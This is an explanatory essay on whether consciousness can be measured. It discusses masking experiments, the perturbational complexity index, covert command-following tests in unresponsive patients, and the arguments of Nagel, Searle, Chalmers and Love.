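# Can consciousness be measured, or must it be taken as given?

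## What it would mean to measure an experience

Philosophers use "phenomenal consciousness" to mean experience, or what it is like for a subject to see red or feel pain. Psychologists and neuroscientists study it mostly by asking people what they saw or felt while recording their brain activity. Philosophers disagree about whether such studies measure experience itself or only the behaviour and brain activity that accompany it. The dispute belongs to epistemology, the theory of knowledge, and to the philosophy of measurement. One ordinary laboratory task raises most of the questions involved.

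*To See or Not to See* (Mathewson, Gratton and colleagues, 2009) describes an experiment in which a volunteer watches a screen. A dark grey disc flashes for 11.7 milliseconds, a single frame of the monitor. The screen goes blank for 47 milliseconds, and then a grey ring appears briefly. The ring tends to stop the volunteer from seeing the disc, an effect psychologists call masking. The volunteer presses one button for "seen" and another for "not seen". On some trials the ring appears without the disc. The eleven volunteers whose data the team analysed pressed "seen" on 70% of the trials with both disc and ring, and on 14% of the trials with only the ring. The disc was the same every time it appeared, so what did the presses measure?

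At a minimum, the experiment measured how well the volunteers could tell a disc from no disc. Psychologists express this as *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), where *H* is the rate of correct "seen" responses, *F* is the rate of false ones, and *z* converts a proportion into a distance along a bell curve, in standard deviations. Rates of 0.70 and 0.14 give about 1.6 (the average of the volunteers' individual values was 1.74), and a score of zero would mean no ability to tell the two apart. Anyone with the data can recompute the figure. But a light sensor wired to a button would also have a *d′*, and few people think a light sensor has experiences.

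The presses also depend on how sure a person wants to be before saying yes. *The discovery of the ability of rod photoreceptors*, a review of research on the faintest visible light, describes a 1942 study by Hecht and colleagues in which observers needed on average about 90 photons at the eye to report a flash 60% of the time. Later experimenters varied the observers' criterion for a "yes" and found that people could detect flashes with a third of that energy or less, though with more false alarms. Some false alarms probably start in the eye. Even in complete darkness, about once every three minutes, a light-sensitive rod cell in a primate's retina produces a signal just like its response to a photon.

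This makes the false alarms hard to interpret. A volunteer who presses "seen" when there was no disc is wrong about the screen, but she may be right about her experience if something did seem to flicker. Mathewson and colleagues excluded one volunteer whose false alarm rate was 85%. That makes sense if the presses are meant to measure what was on the screen, but if they are meant to measure experience, it is less obvious that this volunteer's responses were unreliable.

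Brain recordings alone don't settle the matter. *The phase of ongoing EEG oscillations predicts visual perception* describes a similar task in which subjects detected about half of the identical flashes of light. The timing of the brain's electrical rhythms just before the flash accounted for at least 16% of the variability in detection. So a recording can partly predict the response, but to say that it predicts the experience, we would already need to know how responses and experiences are related, which is the original question.

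### Experience, report and measurement

The volunteer has first-person access to her experience. She doesn't infer from evidence that the disc looked grey to her. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Hard Problem of Consciousness*, people seem to have access to their conscious states simply by having them. This doesn't mean they are always right about them. Everyone else has third-person access, through procedures whose results any competent observer can check, such as a brain scan or a count of button presses. Love (2026), in *Consciousness, AI, and the Limits of Scientific Explanation*, treats third-person access as the defining feature of science, in that any observer, even an alien, could in principle reproduce a scientific finding.

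The philosopher David Chalmers sorts the data in the same way. When somebody listens to music, the sound, the response of the auditory cortex and what the listener says about it are third-person data. How the music sounds to the listener is a first-person datum, and Chalmers (2004) argues in *How Can We Construct a Science of Consciousness?* that a science of music that left it out would be seriously incomplete. The experience is hard to measure because it is private. Nobody has a "consciousness meter" to point at the listener, so other people must rely on behaviour and brain activity.

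Researchers mostly rely on reports. In *The Measurement of Consciousness*, Gamez defines a report of consciousness as a physical behaviour that someone interprets as information about a person's consciousness. Subjects can report by speaking, pushing a button, pulling a lever, or putting their brains into different states inside a scanner to answer questions. The interpretation is essential. Gamez gives a few lines of computer code that print "Yes" in reply to "Are you conscious?" and, when asked, also print that the (supposed) speaker is a kitten. The output has the form of a report, but nobody believes either statement. With human subjects, by contrast, Chalmers notes that researchers treat the subject's words as information about something the subject can observe, much as a scientist accepts a colleague's readings, and suspend judgment only where they have some reason to think the report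 unreliable.

Measuring an experience is also different from detecting it. To detect an experience is to find out whether it is present, as a smoke alarm does with smoke. To measure it is to assign a value on a scale to some property of it that comes in amounts, as a thermometer does with temperature. The third edition of the international vocabulary of metrology, published by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), makes much the same distinction. It defines measurement as obtaining values of a quantity by experiment, and does not apply the term to "nominal" properties, which have no magnitude. A presentation on that edition from the International Measurement Confederation (IMEKO) gives the colour of a paint sample and a two-letter country code as examples.

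By this standard, a single press of "seen" is at most a detection. The volunteers' *d′* is a measurement of their performance. Measuring their experience would require something more, perhaps a value for how vivid the disc looked, but it is disputed whether experience has amounts at all.

Not everyone uses "measurement" so strictly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* finds little consensus among philosophers on how to define it or what can be measured. Browning and Veit (2020), in *The Measurement Problem of Consciousness*, use it for finding out whether consciousness is present, to what degree, and with what features, without taking a side on whether it has degrees. The claim that nobody can measure consciousness may therefore mean that no outside method can even detect an experience, or only that experiences have no amounts to put a number on. Someone could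 accept the second claim and still think that the button works well as a detector.

### Tracks in a bubble chamber

Physicists measure many things that they cannot observe. Gamez's example is a particle in a bubble chamber. This suggests that being unable to observe another person's experience does not by itself rule out measuring it.

In one such chamber, described by CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, the operators hold a liquid mixture of neon and hydrogen at about five atmospheres. Just before the particles arrive, they lower the pressure to about two, which leaves the liquid above its boiling point but not yet boiling. A charged particle passing through knocks electrons off atoms along its path, and the liquid boils there first. Within a few milliseconds the bubbles are about a millimetre across, large enough to photograph.

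Physicists can also use the photograph to calculate a particle's momentum. As Science in School's *Track inspection* explains, a magnetic field in the chamber bends the paths of charged particles, and the radius of the curve depends on the momentum. For a particle moving at right angles to the field, *p* = *qBr*, where *p* is the momentum, *q* the charge, *B* the strength of the field and *r* the radius. Physicists measure *r* on the photograph, know *B* from the magnet, and usually take *q* to be one unit.

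A physicist using a bubble chamber sees a line of bubbles, not the particle that made it, and needs theories of how liquids boil and how magnets act on moving charges to work out the particle's momentum. This is indirect measurement, which means inferring the value of one thing from another using an account of how the two are connected. Gamez considers a subject's report an indirect measurement in the same sense, because the subject's experience never appears in the experimenter's own experience.

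The comparison refutes the quick argument, because it shows that something unobservable can still be measured. But it doesn't show that the button measures experience. The chamber works only because a theory connects tracks to particles, and physicists have tested that theory on magnets, currents and liquids. The connection between a button press and an experience is much less clear. Browning and Veit agree that consciousness has only indirect indicators, and they worry about validity, that is, whether those indicators measure consciousness or something else.

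### Undetectable, primitive or defined

People who doubt that science can measure experience often say that it is "fundamental" or that one must "take it as given". They can mean at least three different things: (1) that experience cannot be detected from outside, (2) that it is primitive, meaning that nothing more basic defines or explains it, or (3) that some fact about it is true by definition, which leaves nothing for an experiment to find out. None of these claims entails another, as ordinary examples show.

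Something can be undetectable without being basic. No method can recover the number of raindrops that fell on a particular field one afternoon a thousand years ago, since no trace of it remains. Yet that number is a plain fact about water, neither basic nor fixed by definition. Often something is undetectable only with a particular instrument. QuarkNet, a physics education programme, points out in its classroom material that electrically neutral particles leave no tracks in a bubble chamber. Neutrons are among these particles, but they consist of quarks, so they aren't basic.

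Electric charge, by contrast, is as good a candidate for a primitive as any, because current physics does not explain an electron's charge in terms of anything simpler. Yet physicists measure charge all the time. In a bubble chamber, for example, the direction in which a particle's track bends shows whether its charge is positive or negative. Since 2019 the International System of Units has fixed the size of the elementary charge in coulombs by definition, but physicists still have to determine by experiment whether a newly found particle carries one such unit, two, or none.

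The standard example of truth by definition is the platinum-iridium bar that once defined the metre. Gamez notes that nobody could check its length, because it was one metre long by definition. This is right about its length *in metres*, but a physicist could still compare the bar with other bars, or with a wavelength of light, and discover that the ratio had changed. The definition only ruled out describing that discovery by saying that the bar was no longer a metre long. The bar was also neither undetectable nor primitive, since it was a piece of metal that anyone in the room could see.

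A primitive property can still be detectable, and the best-known comparisons for experience are with things that physicists measure. Love describes Chalmers as treating consciousness as a basic property "like mass or charge". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chalmers holds that consciousness belongs alongside gravity and electromagnetism, unless one denies that it exists. *Consciousness, Quantum Mechanics, and the Limits of Scientific Objectivism* (2026) suggests that fitting consciousness into science would take an innovation like the one James Clerk Maxwell and others made when they postulated electromagnetic fields. If experience were like charge or the electromagnetic field, we would have reason to expect instruments that could measure it. The conclusion that experience is unmeasurable because it is fundamental needs a further premise about what makes it different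 from charge.

Love and Chalmers differ on whether science could find laws connecting the brain to experience. Chalmers thinks that something in this connection has to be taken as primitive. He hopes that a science of consciousness may still eventually find the laws by using reports, but leaves open whether it will succeed. Love thinks that no third-person method can reach experience, so he doubts that anyone could state or test such laws.

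### Other minds, zombies and inverted colours

The further premise usually draws its support from the old problem of other minds and two thought experiments. The volunteer knows that she saw something, but the experimenter knows only that she pressed a button and that he has experiences when he presses such buttons himself. He cannot observe whether she does too. In daily life nobody hesitates to assume that other people have experiences, but it is difficult to say what justifies this confidence.

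In philosophy, a zombie is a creature physically identical to a human being but with no experience at all. A zombie volunteer would press "seen" on the same trials as its human counterpart, show the same brain rhythms, and insist afterwards that the disc had looked grey. No physical test could tell the two apart, because they are physically identical by definition. Chalmers uses zombies to argue that experience is not a function that the brain performs. If it were, and if someone had analysed it correctly, a creature with all the functions and no experience should be as inconceivable as a four-sided triangle.

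In the inverted-colours thought experiment, we accept that the other person has experiences but doubt that we know what they are like. Gamez imagines two people who learned the word "red" as children while looking at 700-nanometre light. Suppose that this light gives one of them the colour experience that the other would call turquoise, and that the rest of their colours are swapped to match. Both say that blood is red, and they sort paint samples identically. Because their reports agree completely, the reports cannot reveal that their experiences differ.

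How much this proves depends on what we think conceivability shows. Nobody has offered evidence that zombies exist, and Chalmers finds it plausible that the right sort of brain process always comes with the matching experience. The thought experiments are meant to show that this link isn't logically necessary, so physical facts alone don't guarantee the experience. Those who hold that experience just is a function reply that it only *seems* separable from the functions, and that a good enough theory would explain why.

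This leaves four positions on the button press. The first is that the press can measure experience indirectly, or at least detect it, if researchers can find good enough grounds for trusting the link between the two. The second, which some hold, is that experience is a basic feature of the world that no third-person method reaches, so the press is evidence about behaviour and never a measurement of what the volunteer felt. The third is Gamez's view that science can measure experience only after assuming, without proof, that some reference system is conscious. Gamez chooses the normally functioning adult human brain. The fourth, which Love attributes to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that once science has explained the press and everything else the volunteer does and is disposed to do, nothing is left to measure.

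## The case that consciousness can be measured indirectly

People who think science can measure experience usually argue that researchers can infer it from its effects, as physicists infer a particle from its track of bubbles. In *Understanding Consciousness*, a 2009 Scientific American column, the neuroscientist Christof Koch gives the example of a black hole, which astronomers locate by the pull of its gravity on nearby stars. Koch expects researchers to build better "consciousness meters" in time.

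A single effect would be weak evidence. Whether a volunteer presses "seen" depends partly on how cautious they are, and a brain recording has different weaknesses, such as interference from scalp muscles. If two such indicators agree under many different conditions, both are most likely responding to the same thing.

Defenders of this view don't claim to rule out zombies. Astronomers can't rule out by logic alone that the stars swerve for no reason, but they accept the black hole because it best explains the stars' paths. The comparison is imperfect because the paths would have no explanation without the black hole, whereas a complete account of a volunteer's nerves and muscles might explain the button press without mentioning experience. Defenders can answer that experience may be some of the brain activity in that account, in which case the account hasn't left it out.

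Koch also describes an experiment in which the psychologists Navindra Persaud, Peter McLeod and Alan Cowey looked for a sign of consciousness other than a report. Volunteers studied strings of letters that followed hidden rules, then judged whether new strings followed them too, and bet one or two dollars on each judgment. Most of their judgments were right, but they usually bet only one dollar. Koch concludes that they were using rules they were not conscious of. An advantage of this method is that experimenters don't have to ask about experience. But a cautious person may bet low even when fairly sure, and the method cannot be used with a patient who cannot act at all.

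### A magnetic pulse and its echo

The best-known attempt to measure consciousness without the subject's cooperation is the perturbational complexity index, or PCI. In *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*, Casali and colleagues (2013) start from the claim that every experience is both differentiated, meaning that its specific features set it apart from a great many others, and integrated, meaning that it doesn't divide into independent parts. (Giulio Tononi, a co-author, built integrated information theory on similar claims.) They reason that a conscious brain must therefore have many regions that influence one another but still behave differently. To test this, they disturb the brain and measure how complex the response is.

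1. The researchers hold a coil against the subject's head and send a brief, strong current through it. Ziemann, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, give typical values of about 5,000 amperes for a few hundred microseconds. The magnetic field passes through the skull and induces an electric field in a patch of cortex, the brain's outer layer. This is transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS).
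2. Sixty electrodes on the scalp record the brain's electrical response during the next 300 milliseconds. This kind of recording is electroencephalography (EEG). The researchers repeat the pulse about 200 times and average the recordings, so that activity unrelated to the pulse largely cancels out.
3. From the voltages on the scalp, a computer model estimates the currents at thousands of points on the cortex. A statistical test then picks out the points and moments at which the pulse made a significant difference. The result is a grid with a row for each point and a column for each moment, containing 1 where there was a significant response and 0 elsewhere.
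4. An algorithm compresses the grid, much as a computer compresses a file. It cuts the digits into pieces, ending each piece as soon as it forms a sequence that has not occurred before. Sixteen digits that alternate 0101… need only three pieces (0, then 1, then a remainder that repeats them), whereas 0001101001000101 needs six.
5. The researchers adjust the number of pieces for the size of the grid and for the share of 1s in it.

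If *c* is the number of pieces, *L* the number of cells in the grid and *p* the share of cells that contain a 1, then

PCI = *c* log₂ *L* / (*L* × *H*), where *H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

*H* is the entropy of the grid. Dividing by *H* corrects for the fact that a grid with very few 1s compresses well however the 1s are arranged. In a large grid, a random scatter of 1s gives a value close to 1, and a very regular pattern gives a value close to 0.

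The PCI depends on both how much of the brain responds to the pulse and how varied the responses are, as one volunteer's recordings show. When the volunteer was awake, the pulse set off a chain of different responses across the cortex, and the PCI was 0.51. In deep sleep, the same pulse caused only a short, local response, and the PCI was 0.21. The researchers then raised the strength of the electric field from 90 to 160 volts per metre. Many regions now responded, but they all just stayed active for a few hundred milliseconds. That pattern compresses well, so the PCI was only 0.23.

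### Where to draw the line

Casali and colleagues calculated the index for 32 healthy volunteers and 20 patients with severe brain injuries. Patients in a vegetative state, which many doctors now call unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, open their eyes but show only reflexes. Minimally conscious patients show some purposeful behaviour, but inconsistently. The two patients with locked-in syndrome were fully aware but almost completely paralysed, and could communicate only by moving their eyes up and down.

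| Condition | People | Range of PCI |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy, awake | 32 | 0.44–0.67 |
| Healthy, partly sedated with propofol | 6 | 0.34–0.42 |
| Healthy, in deep sleep or under anaesthesia | 24 | 0.12–0.31 |
| Locked-in syndrome | 2 | 0.51–0.62 |
| Recently emerged from a minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.37–0.52 |
| Minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.32–0.49 |
| Vegetative state | 6 | 0.19–0.31 |

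The index values for awake and unconscious volunteers don't overlap. The anaesthetics in the study (midazolam, xenon and propofol) act on the brain in different ways, yet each lowered the index to about the level of deep sleep. This suggests that the index reflects something the drugs and sleep have in common, rather than the chemistry of one drug.

However, sleeping and anaesthetised people stop responding as well as losing consciousness. To separate the two, researchers need to test people who have experiences but don't respond. Casali and colleagues had one such case, a healthy volunteer who scored 0.46 during rapid eye movement (REM) sleep and reported a dream on waking. They described their study as hypothesis-generating and called for further tests on dreamers and on people under ketamine, an anaesthetic that can leave people unresponsive but still conscious.

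In *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016) included both conscious and unconscious conditions. Their benchmark group was 150 people, some healthy and some brain-injured, who could all communicate and so confirm whether they had been conscious. A cut-off of 0.31 on the index separated the conscious from the unconscious conditions without error. However, the team chose the cut-off to fit this group, so the perfect score does not predict how well it would work on other people.

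Casarotto and colleagues then applied it to 81 patients who could not communicate. Of the 38 who were minimally conscious, 36 (94.7%) scored above the cut-off. So did 9 of the 43 in a vegetative state, whose behaviour showed no sign of consciousness.

Those nine patients may have had experiences they could not express, or the index may have been wrong about them. The researchers write cautiously that such patients "may retain a capacity for consciousness". The patients could not tell anyone whether they were conscious, and the cut-off cannot settle the question because it was based on other people's reports. The researchers set it at 0.31 because that number separated people who said they had been conscious from people who said they had not. If those reports were systematically wrong, the index would be wrong in the same way.

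Reports of having experienced nothing are more doubtful than reports of having experienced something. Someone who wakes from an anaesthetic with no memories may have had no experiences, or may have forgotten them. Jimenez, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness Under the Spotlight*, describe a similar problem in perception experiments, where volunteers may notice something but forget it before anybody asks. If some of the "unconscious" people in the benchmark group had experiences and forgot them, the true cut-off could be lower than 0.31.

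Doctors diagnose a minimally conscious state from behaviour, so the figure of 94.7% measures how often the index agreed with a bedside examination. That agreement is still impressive for a method that ignores behaviour.

A team in Moscow later repeated the test with the same cut-off of 0.31. Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, found that 11 of 12 minimally conscious patients scored above it, as did 4 of 11 unresponsive ones. The two people who analysed the recordings didn't know the patients' diagnoses, which guards against bias, but one of them was Casarotto, so the replication was not entirely independent. With only 12 minimally conscious patients, the result is also compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 62%.

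Sinitsyn and colleagues had six-month outcomes for three of the four unresponsive patients with high scores. One had become minimally conscious and two had not improved. The researchers had no outcomes for patients with low scores, so these results can't show whether a high score predicts recovery.

### Following commands without moving

A paralysed patient may still be able to follow an instruction mentally. Koch describes how Adrian Owen's group at the University of Cambridge tested a young woman who met all the criteria for a vegetative state after a car accident. They asked her to imagine playing tennis or walking through the rooms of her house while they recorded her brain activity with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). The same brain regions became active as in healthy volunteers doing these tasks. The activity also lasted much longer than the spoken words and was specific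 to the task, so Koch rules out a reflex and concludes that she was conscious at least some of the time. Researchers scanned 17 other vegetative patients and found only one who responded like this.

Yelena Bodien and colleagues later found many more such patients in a study at six international centres, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2024. According to HealthDay's *Study Detects Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Patients With Disorders of Consciousness* (2024), the researchers tested 353 adults with disorders of consciousness using fMRI, EEG or both. Of the 241 who showed no visible response to commands, 60 (25%) responded in their brain activity, which neurologists call cognitive motor dissociation. The participants were a convenience sample, meaning patients the centres happened to be able to include, so the proportion among all such patients could be different.

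These tests miss many people who can follow commands. In the same study, another 112 participants visibly followed commands at the bedside, but the scanner or EEG picked up a response in only 43 of them (38%). The tasks require hearing, language, memory and sustained attention, and a patient may lack any of these and still feel pain. A negative result is therefore poor evidence that a patient has no experiences.

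Positive results can be wrong too. In *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following*, Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026) ran ten published methods of analysis on EEG recordings from patients who had received no command, so every positive result was a false alarm. Seven of the methods gave false alarms for at most 6.9% of the patients, but the other three gave them for 14% to 23%. Among people comatose after a cardiac arrest, those three gave false alarms for 12% to 27%.

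One of the three treated several estimates from the same stretch of recording as if they were independent, which made its results look more certain than they were. Gorenshtein and colleagues corrected this by treating each command as a single unit. In patients not used to develop the correction, the share of false alarms fell from 22.9% to 0.8%. The corrected method still detected a response in 93.4% of sessions in which stroke patients were alternating between rest and imagined movement. So this looks like a fixable statistical fault, not a reason to abandon such tests. But it means a figure like Bodien's 25% depends partly on how each centre analysed its EEG recordings.

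Even a flawless test of this kind would still depend on reports. By Gamez's definition, a patient who imagines tennis to answer a question is making a report with her brain instead of her hand. A brain could possibly obey a command without any experience, but the same is true when a patient squeezes a doctor's hand, and doctors accept the squeeze as a sign of consciousness. The tests add to the case for indirect measurement by correcting another third-person method, the bedside examination, which they have shown to overlook some conscious people.

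### The argument from clinical use

If these methods help doctors make better decisions about patients, that seems to be evidence that the methods track consciousness. The best support so far comes from studies of recovery. Gorenshtein and colleagues cite earlier research linking hidden responses to commands with faster and more complete recovery. *Towards the use of functional near-infrared spectroscopy as an assessment tool* (2026) reviews a method that uses light to measure blood oxygen in the brain. It describes a study that found hidden awareness in 7 of 50 patients, and those seven were also more likely to do well.

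In October 2026, researchers at Columbia University had unresponsive patients in intensive care try to raise or lower the pitch of a beeping tone with their brain activity. Columbia University Irving Medical Center (2026) describes in *A Brain-Computer Interface May Give Unresponsive ICU Patients a Voice* how a computer translated their EEG signals into the pitch. Lenz (2026) reports in *Jeder Dritte im scheinbaren Koma steuert einen Computer mit Gedanken* that about one in three managed it, and that they recovered markedly more often than the others. Jan Claassen, who led the study, calls the device "only a first step", but hopes that such patients will eventually use one to communicate. If they could, doctors would be able to question some of the people whose consciousness can now be judged only from the indices.

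Recovery shows that the tests detect something medically important, but it is weaker evidence about experience than about the state of the brain. A patient whose cortex is largely intact would probably have a better chance of recovery whether or not she was having experiences on the day of the test.

An index may help an anaesthetist choose a dose even if it is a poor general measure of consciousness. One example is the bispectral index, which monitors calculate from the EEG of patients under anaesthesia. Casali and colleagues point out that it varies widely between people and between drugs, and that it cannot reliably tell conscious from unconscious patients with brain injuries.

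*Computer vision detects covert voluntary facial movements in unresponsive brain injury patients* (2025) notes that no technique for finding hidden consciousness has come into widespread use. European and American guidelines weakly recommend testing responses to commands with EEG or fMRI, the American ones when bedside findings remain ambiguous. According to Sinitsyn and colleagues, guidelines also mention the perturbational complexity index as one way to tell minimally conscious patients from unresponsive ones.

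Part of the reason is practical. In Moscow, each session took two and a half to three hours, and half of the patients could manage the pulse at only one place on the head. Cambridge researchers who worked on the Bodien study have called for methods easier than fMRI or EEG tasks. Promising trials therefore support the argument from successful use, but the methods have not yet had much success in everyday use.

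### Can the index outgrow reports?

A car's speedometer shows what is unusual about measuring experience. As Pradhan (2025) explains in *On the measurability of consciousness*, the instrument doesn't detect the car's speed directly. A sensor counts the wheel's turns, and the speed is calculated as *S* = *π* × *D* × *W*, where *D* is the tyre's diameter and *W* is the number of turns per second. If someone fits larger tyres, the speedometer will read too low. The driver can discover this by timing the car over a measured kilometre, which doesn't involve the wheel sensor.

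The only comparable check on experience seems to be to ask the person. Koch himself writes that the "ultimate judge of any conscious feeling is the subject itself". If that is always true, an index can only predict what people would say if they could speak. It might still be very useful, but whenever it conflicted with a sincere report, we would have to say the index was wrong.

Defenders reply that a measure can become more reliable than the evidence first used to test it. People first judged thermometers by whether they agreed with the feeling of hot and cold, and later used thermometers to correct that feeling. The perturbational complexity index has made part of the same progress. A person under ketamine looks as unconscious as a person under propofol, but the index distinguishes them, and their later reports agree with it. In such cases the index is a better guide to consciousness than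 behaviour at the time. Reports are still the final test of whether the index is right, however, so it has improved only on behaviour.

The index can likewise outgrow its dependence on reports only if it gives researchers good reason to reject one. Suppose that a woman scores 0.50 during an operation and says on waking that she experienced nothing. One researcher might conclude that she has forgotten, and another that the index wrongly indicated consciousness. They could check whether her anaesthetic is known to block memory, or whether she squeezed a hand on request during the operation. If this sort of evidence supported the index in case after case, it would become unreasonable always to trust the report over the index.

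This reply is strong for adult humans, because researchers can check the index, behaviour, memory and later reports against one another in many cases. It is weaker for subjects who have never been able to report anything. In *Consciousness science*, Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025) count developing valid tests among the field's open challenges, and want tests that also work for infants, fetuses, animals, lab-grown brain tissue and AI systems. None of these could have been in the benchmark group, so applying the cut-off of 0.31 to them would require a theory of why complex brain responses go with experience.

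## The case that experience is fundamental and out of reach of third-person methods

Some philosophers doubt that third-person methods could ever explain why experience accompanies certain brain responses, or confirm such an explanation if someone guessed it. They have three distinct arguments, which are easy to confuse.

### Science as a view from nowhere

Love has the most direct argument:

1. Science is third-personal by its nature. Its findings don't depend on who makes them.
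2. Experience is first-personal by its nature. What makes something an experience of red is how it appears to the person having it.
3. Nothing can take us from a third-person description to a first-person one, even in principle.
4. So anyone who tries to explain or measure experience scientifically is making a category error. Experience is the wrong sort of thing for the method, and better instruments won't help.

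Love does not object to research on anaesthesia or on the brain activity that accompanies experience. In his view, the perturbational complexity index could be a respectable measure of how a brain responds to a magnetic pulse, but it does not measure experience.

To help readers notice the error, Love offers a "Meaning of Life test", which replaces "consciousness" in a claim with "the Meaning of Life". If the result is obviously absurd, the original may be too. He applies the test to the title of Tononi's paper "Consciousness as Integrated Information: a Provisional Manifesto" and ridicules the result, "The Meaning of Life as Integrated Information". Surveys can show when people feel that their lives have meaning, and how this varies with age and culture, but no survey will show what the meaning of life is. Love thinks neuroscience has the same limit when it studies experience.

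The test is too easy to fail. "The patient regained consciousness at four o'clock" becomes ridiculous under the same substitution, yet nurses write such things every day and are usually right. "Some patients keep a form of consciousness under ketamine" also becomes ridiculous, and it is about experience, so Love couldn't dismiss both examples as records of wakefulness. Consciousness also differs from the meaning of life. People who disagree about the meaning of life may not be disagreeing about a fact, but there is a fact about whether the volunteer in the masking experiment experienced a grey disc. The test may illustrate Love's conclusion for someone who already accepts it, but support for that conclusion has to come from the premises.

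The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which Love defends against an objection from physics. On relational interpretations of quantum mechanics, a physical system has a definite state only relative to some other system, so physics might seem to contain perspectives already. Love answers that the laws connecting those perspectives are the same for everybody. Physicists can use them to convert one system's description into another's, but there is no comparable rule for converting a description of neurons into the look of red. Nobody has such a rule now, but the dispute is over whether there could be one.

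Love takes much of this from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (2024), first published in 1974, Nagel asks what being a bat is like for the bat. Bats' senses are very unlike ours, and most bats perceive the world mainly by sonar, shrieking and picking up the echoes. A person can try to imagine having webbed arms and spending the day upside down in an attic, but that only tells her what it would be like for *her* to behave like a bat.

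Nagel then compares experience with lightning. A Martian without vision could never share the way lightning looks to humans, but could still understand it as an electrical discharge. Scientists get closer to what lightning really is by leaving the human viewpoint behind. Nagel thinks this cannot work for experience, because the viewpoint is part of what they are trying to understand. Without the bat's point of view, it is hard to see what would remain of what it was like to be the bat.

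Nagel's conclusion is more modest than Love's. He says that nobody yet has any conception of how experiences could be physical processes, but he doesn't deny that they are. The point of view he has in mind belongs to a type of creature rather than to an individual, so he doesn't treat experience as private. One person can know and say what another's experience is like, and in that sense he even calls facts about experience "perfectly objective". He thinks that science needs to expand, and in the new preface he complains that people have misread him as putting consciousness beyond scientific understanding altogether.

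One expansion Nagel suggests is an "objective phenomenology", a way of describing experiences that even creatures incapable of having them could understand. It might convey to a person blind from birth part of what it is like to see. Nagel thinks the structure of perception might be easier to convey, even if something is always left out, but comparisons such as "red is like the sound of a trumpet" won't help. He returned to the problem in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). A review in The New York Review of Books describes the book's idea of "mental objectivity", which involves thinking of our own experiences as only one kind among others. Love considers the book an admirable failure and suggests that if Nagel couldn't unite the subjective and objective standpoints, perhaps nobody can, though one philosopher's failure is weak evidence that it can't be done.

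Another of Nagel's examples counts against Love. Someone who has never heard of metamorphosis locks a caterpillar in a sterile safe, opens it weeks later and finds a butterfly. If she knows the safe stayed shut, she has good reason to believe the butterfly was once the caterpillar, though she has no idea how it changed. Likewise, Nagel argues, we may have evidence that experiences are physical processes without understanding how that could be true. Researchers might similarly have good evidence that a certain brain response comes with pain without knowing why. They could still use the response to detect pain, because detection requires only a reliable connection, not the kind of understanding Nagel's argument is about.

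### Two senses of "subjective"

In *How to study consciousness scientifically*, the philosopher John Searle (1998) says that arguments like Love's depend on an ambiguity in the word "subjective", which can describe either a claim or a thing. A claim is *epistemically* subjective if nobody can settle it independently of people's attitudes, which is true of "Rembrandt was a better painter than Rubens" but not of "Rembrandt was born in 1606". A thing is *ontologically* subjective if it exists only when somebody experiences it, as Searle's back pain does and mountains don't. Yet it isn't a matter of opinion that his back hurts. Science has to be epistemically objective, since its results can't depend on how the investigators feel, but Searle thinks this doesn't stop scientists from studying things that exist only in somebody's experience.

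This weakens the charge of a category error. Asking what the number seven weighs is a category error because no answer would make sense, but the question of whether Searle's back hurts has an answer, which Searle knows.

Still, Love has a good rejoinder. His complaint was that only Searle has access to the pain, whereas anyone can in principle reproduce a scientific finding. That doesn't make experience a matter of taste. No one can establish some facts, such as how many raindrops fell on a field a thousand years ago. Searle moves too quickly from "it is a fact that I have a pain" to "others can come to know this as scientists know things". Love cites pain research in support, where no biomarker can prove or disprove another person's pain and the patient's own report remains the gold standard.

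To answer this, Searle has to rely on the familiar point that scientists study black holes and other things that nobody observes. The disagreement is then about whether third-person evidence can support conclusions about experience, and Love partly concedes that it can. When critics ask whether Love's view prevents us from saying that a calculator isn't conscious, he replies that we can say so with confidence, just as we can reject the idea that the pinnacle of human existence is eating a particular snack while standing on one leg. He says we reach the conclusion by analogy with ourselves, using behaviour, physiology and evolutionary history, but he doesn't think this settles the question scientifically.

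But behaviour and physiology are third-person evidence. If they can make it reasonable to believe that a dog feels pain and that a calculator doesn't, they already serve as a rough, indirect detector of experience. Love can still say that such evidence is never conclusive and that nobody can test the analogy itself. That is a serious worry about how far to trust a measure of experience, but it is far from showing that trying to make one is confused.

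Some critics think Searle understates what he is asking for. Ananth argues that Searle's approach would require a revolution in how scientists study consciousness, and that Searle gives them little reason to undertake it. Nagel would probably agree that a revolution is required, but he thinks the reality of consciousness is enough reason to undertake one.

### Is experience like electric charge?

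Searle compares the puzzle of consciousness to that of electromagnetism, which made no sense to people who had only Newton's mechanics. He expects the mystery to fade once biologists know how the brain causes experience. But Chalmers notes that physicists never explained electromagnetism in mechanical terms. Instead, they accepted charge and electromagnetic forces as basic and looked for the laws that govern them.

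Chalmers (1995), in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, argues that physical accounts leave experience unexplained because they explain only how things are put together and what they do. That is enough to explain genes, since biologists who have shown how DNA stores and transmits hereditary information have explained how it is a gene. But after a full account of how a brain discriminates red light, stores the information and reports it, we can still ask why any of this comes with an experience. Chalmers also thinks zombies, physical duplicates of us that lack experience, are conceivable, and infers that the physical facts don't entail experience. He concludes that experience is a fundamental feature of the world, alongside mass, charge and space-time, and that psychophysical laws specify which physical processes give rise to which experiences.

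Even if this is right, it doesn't follow that experience is unmeasurable, since physicists measure charge.

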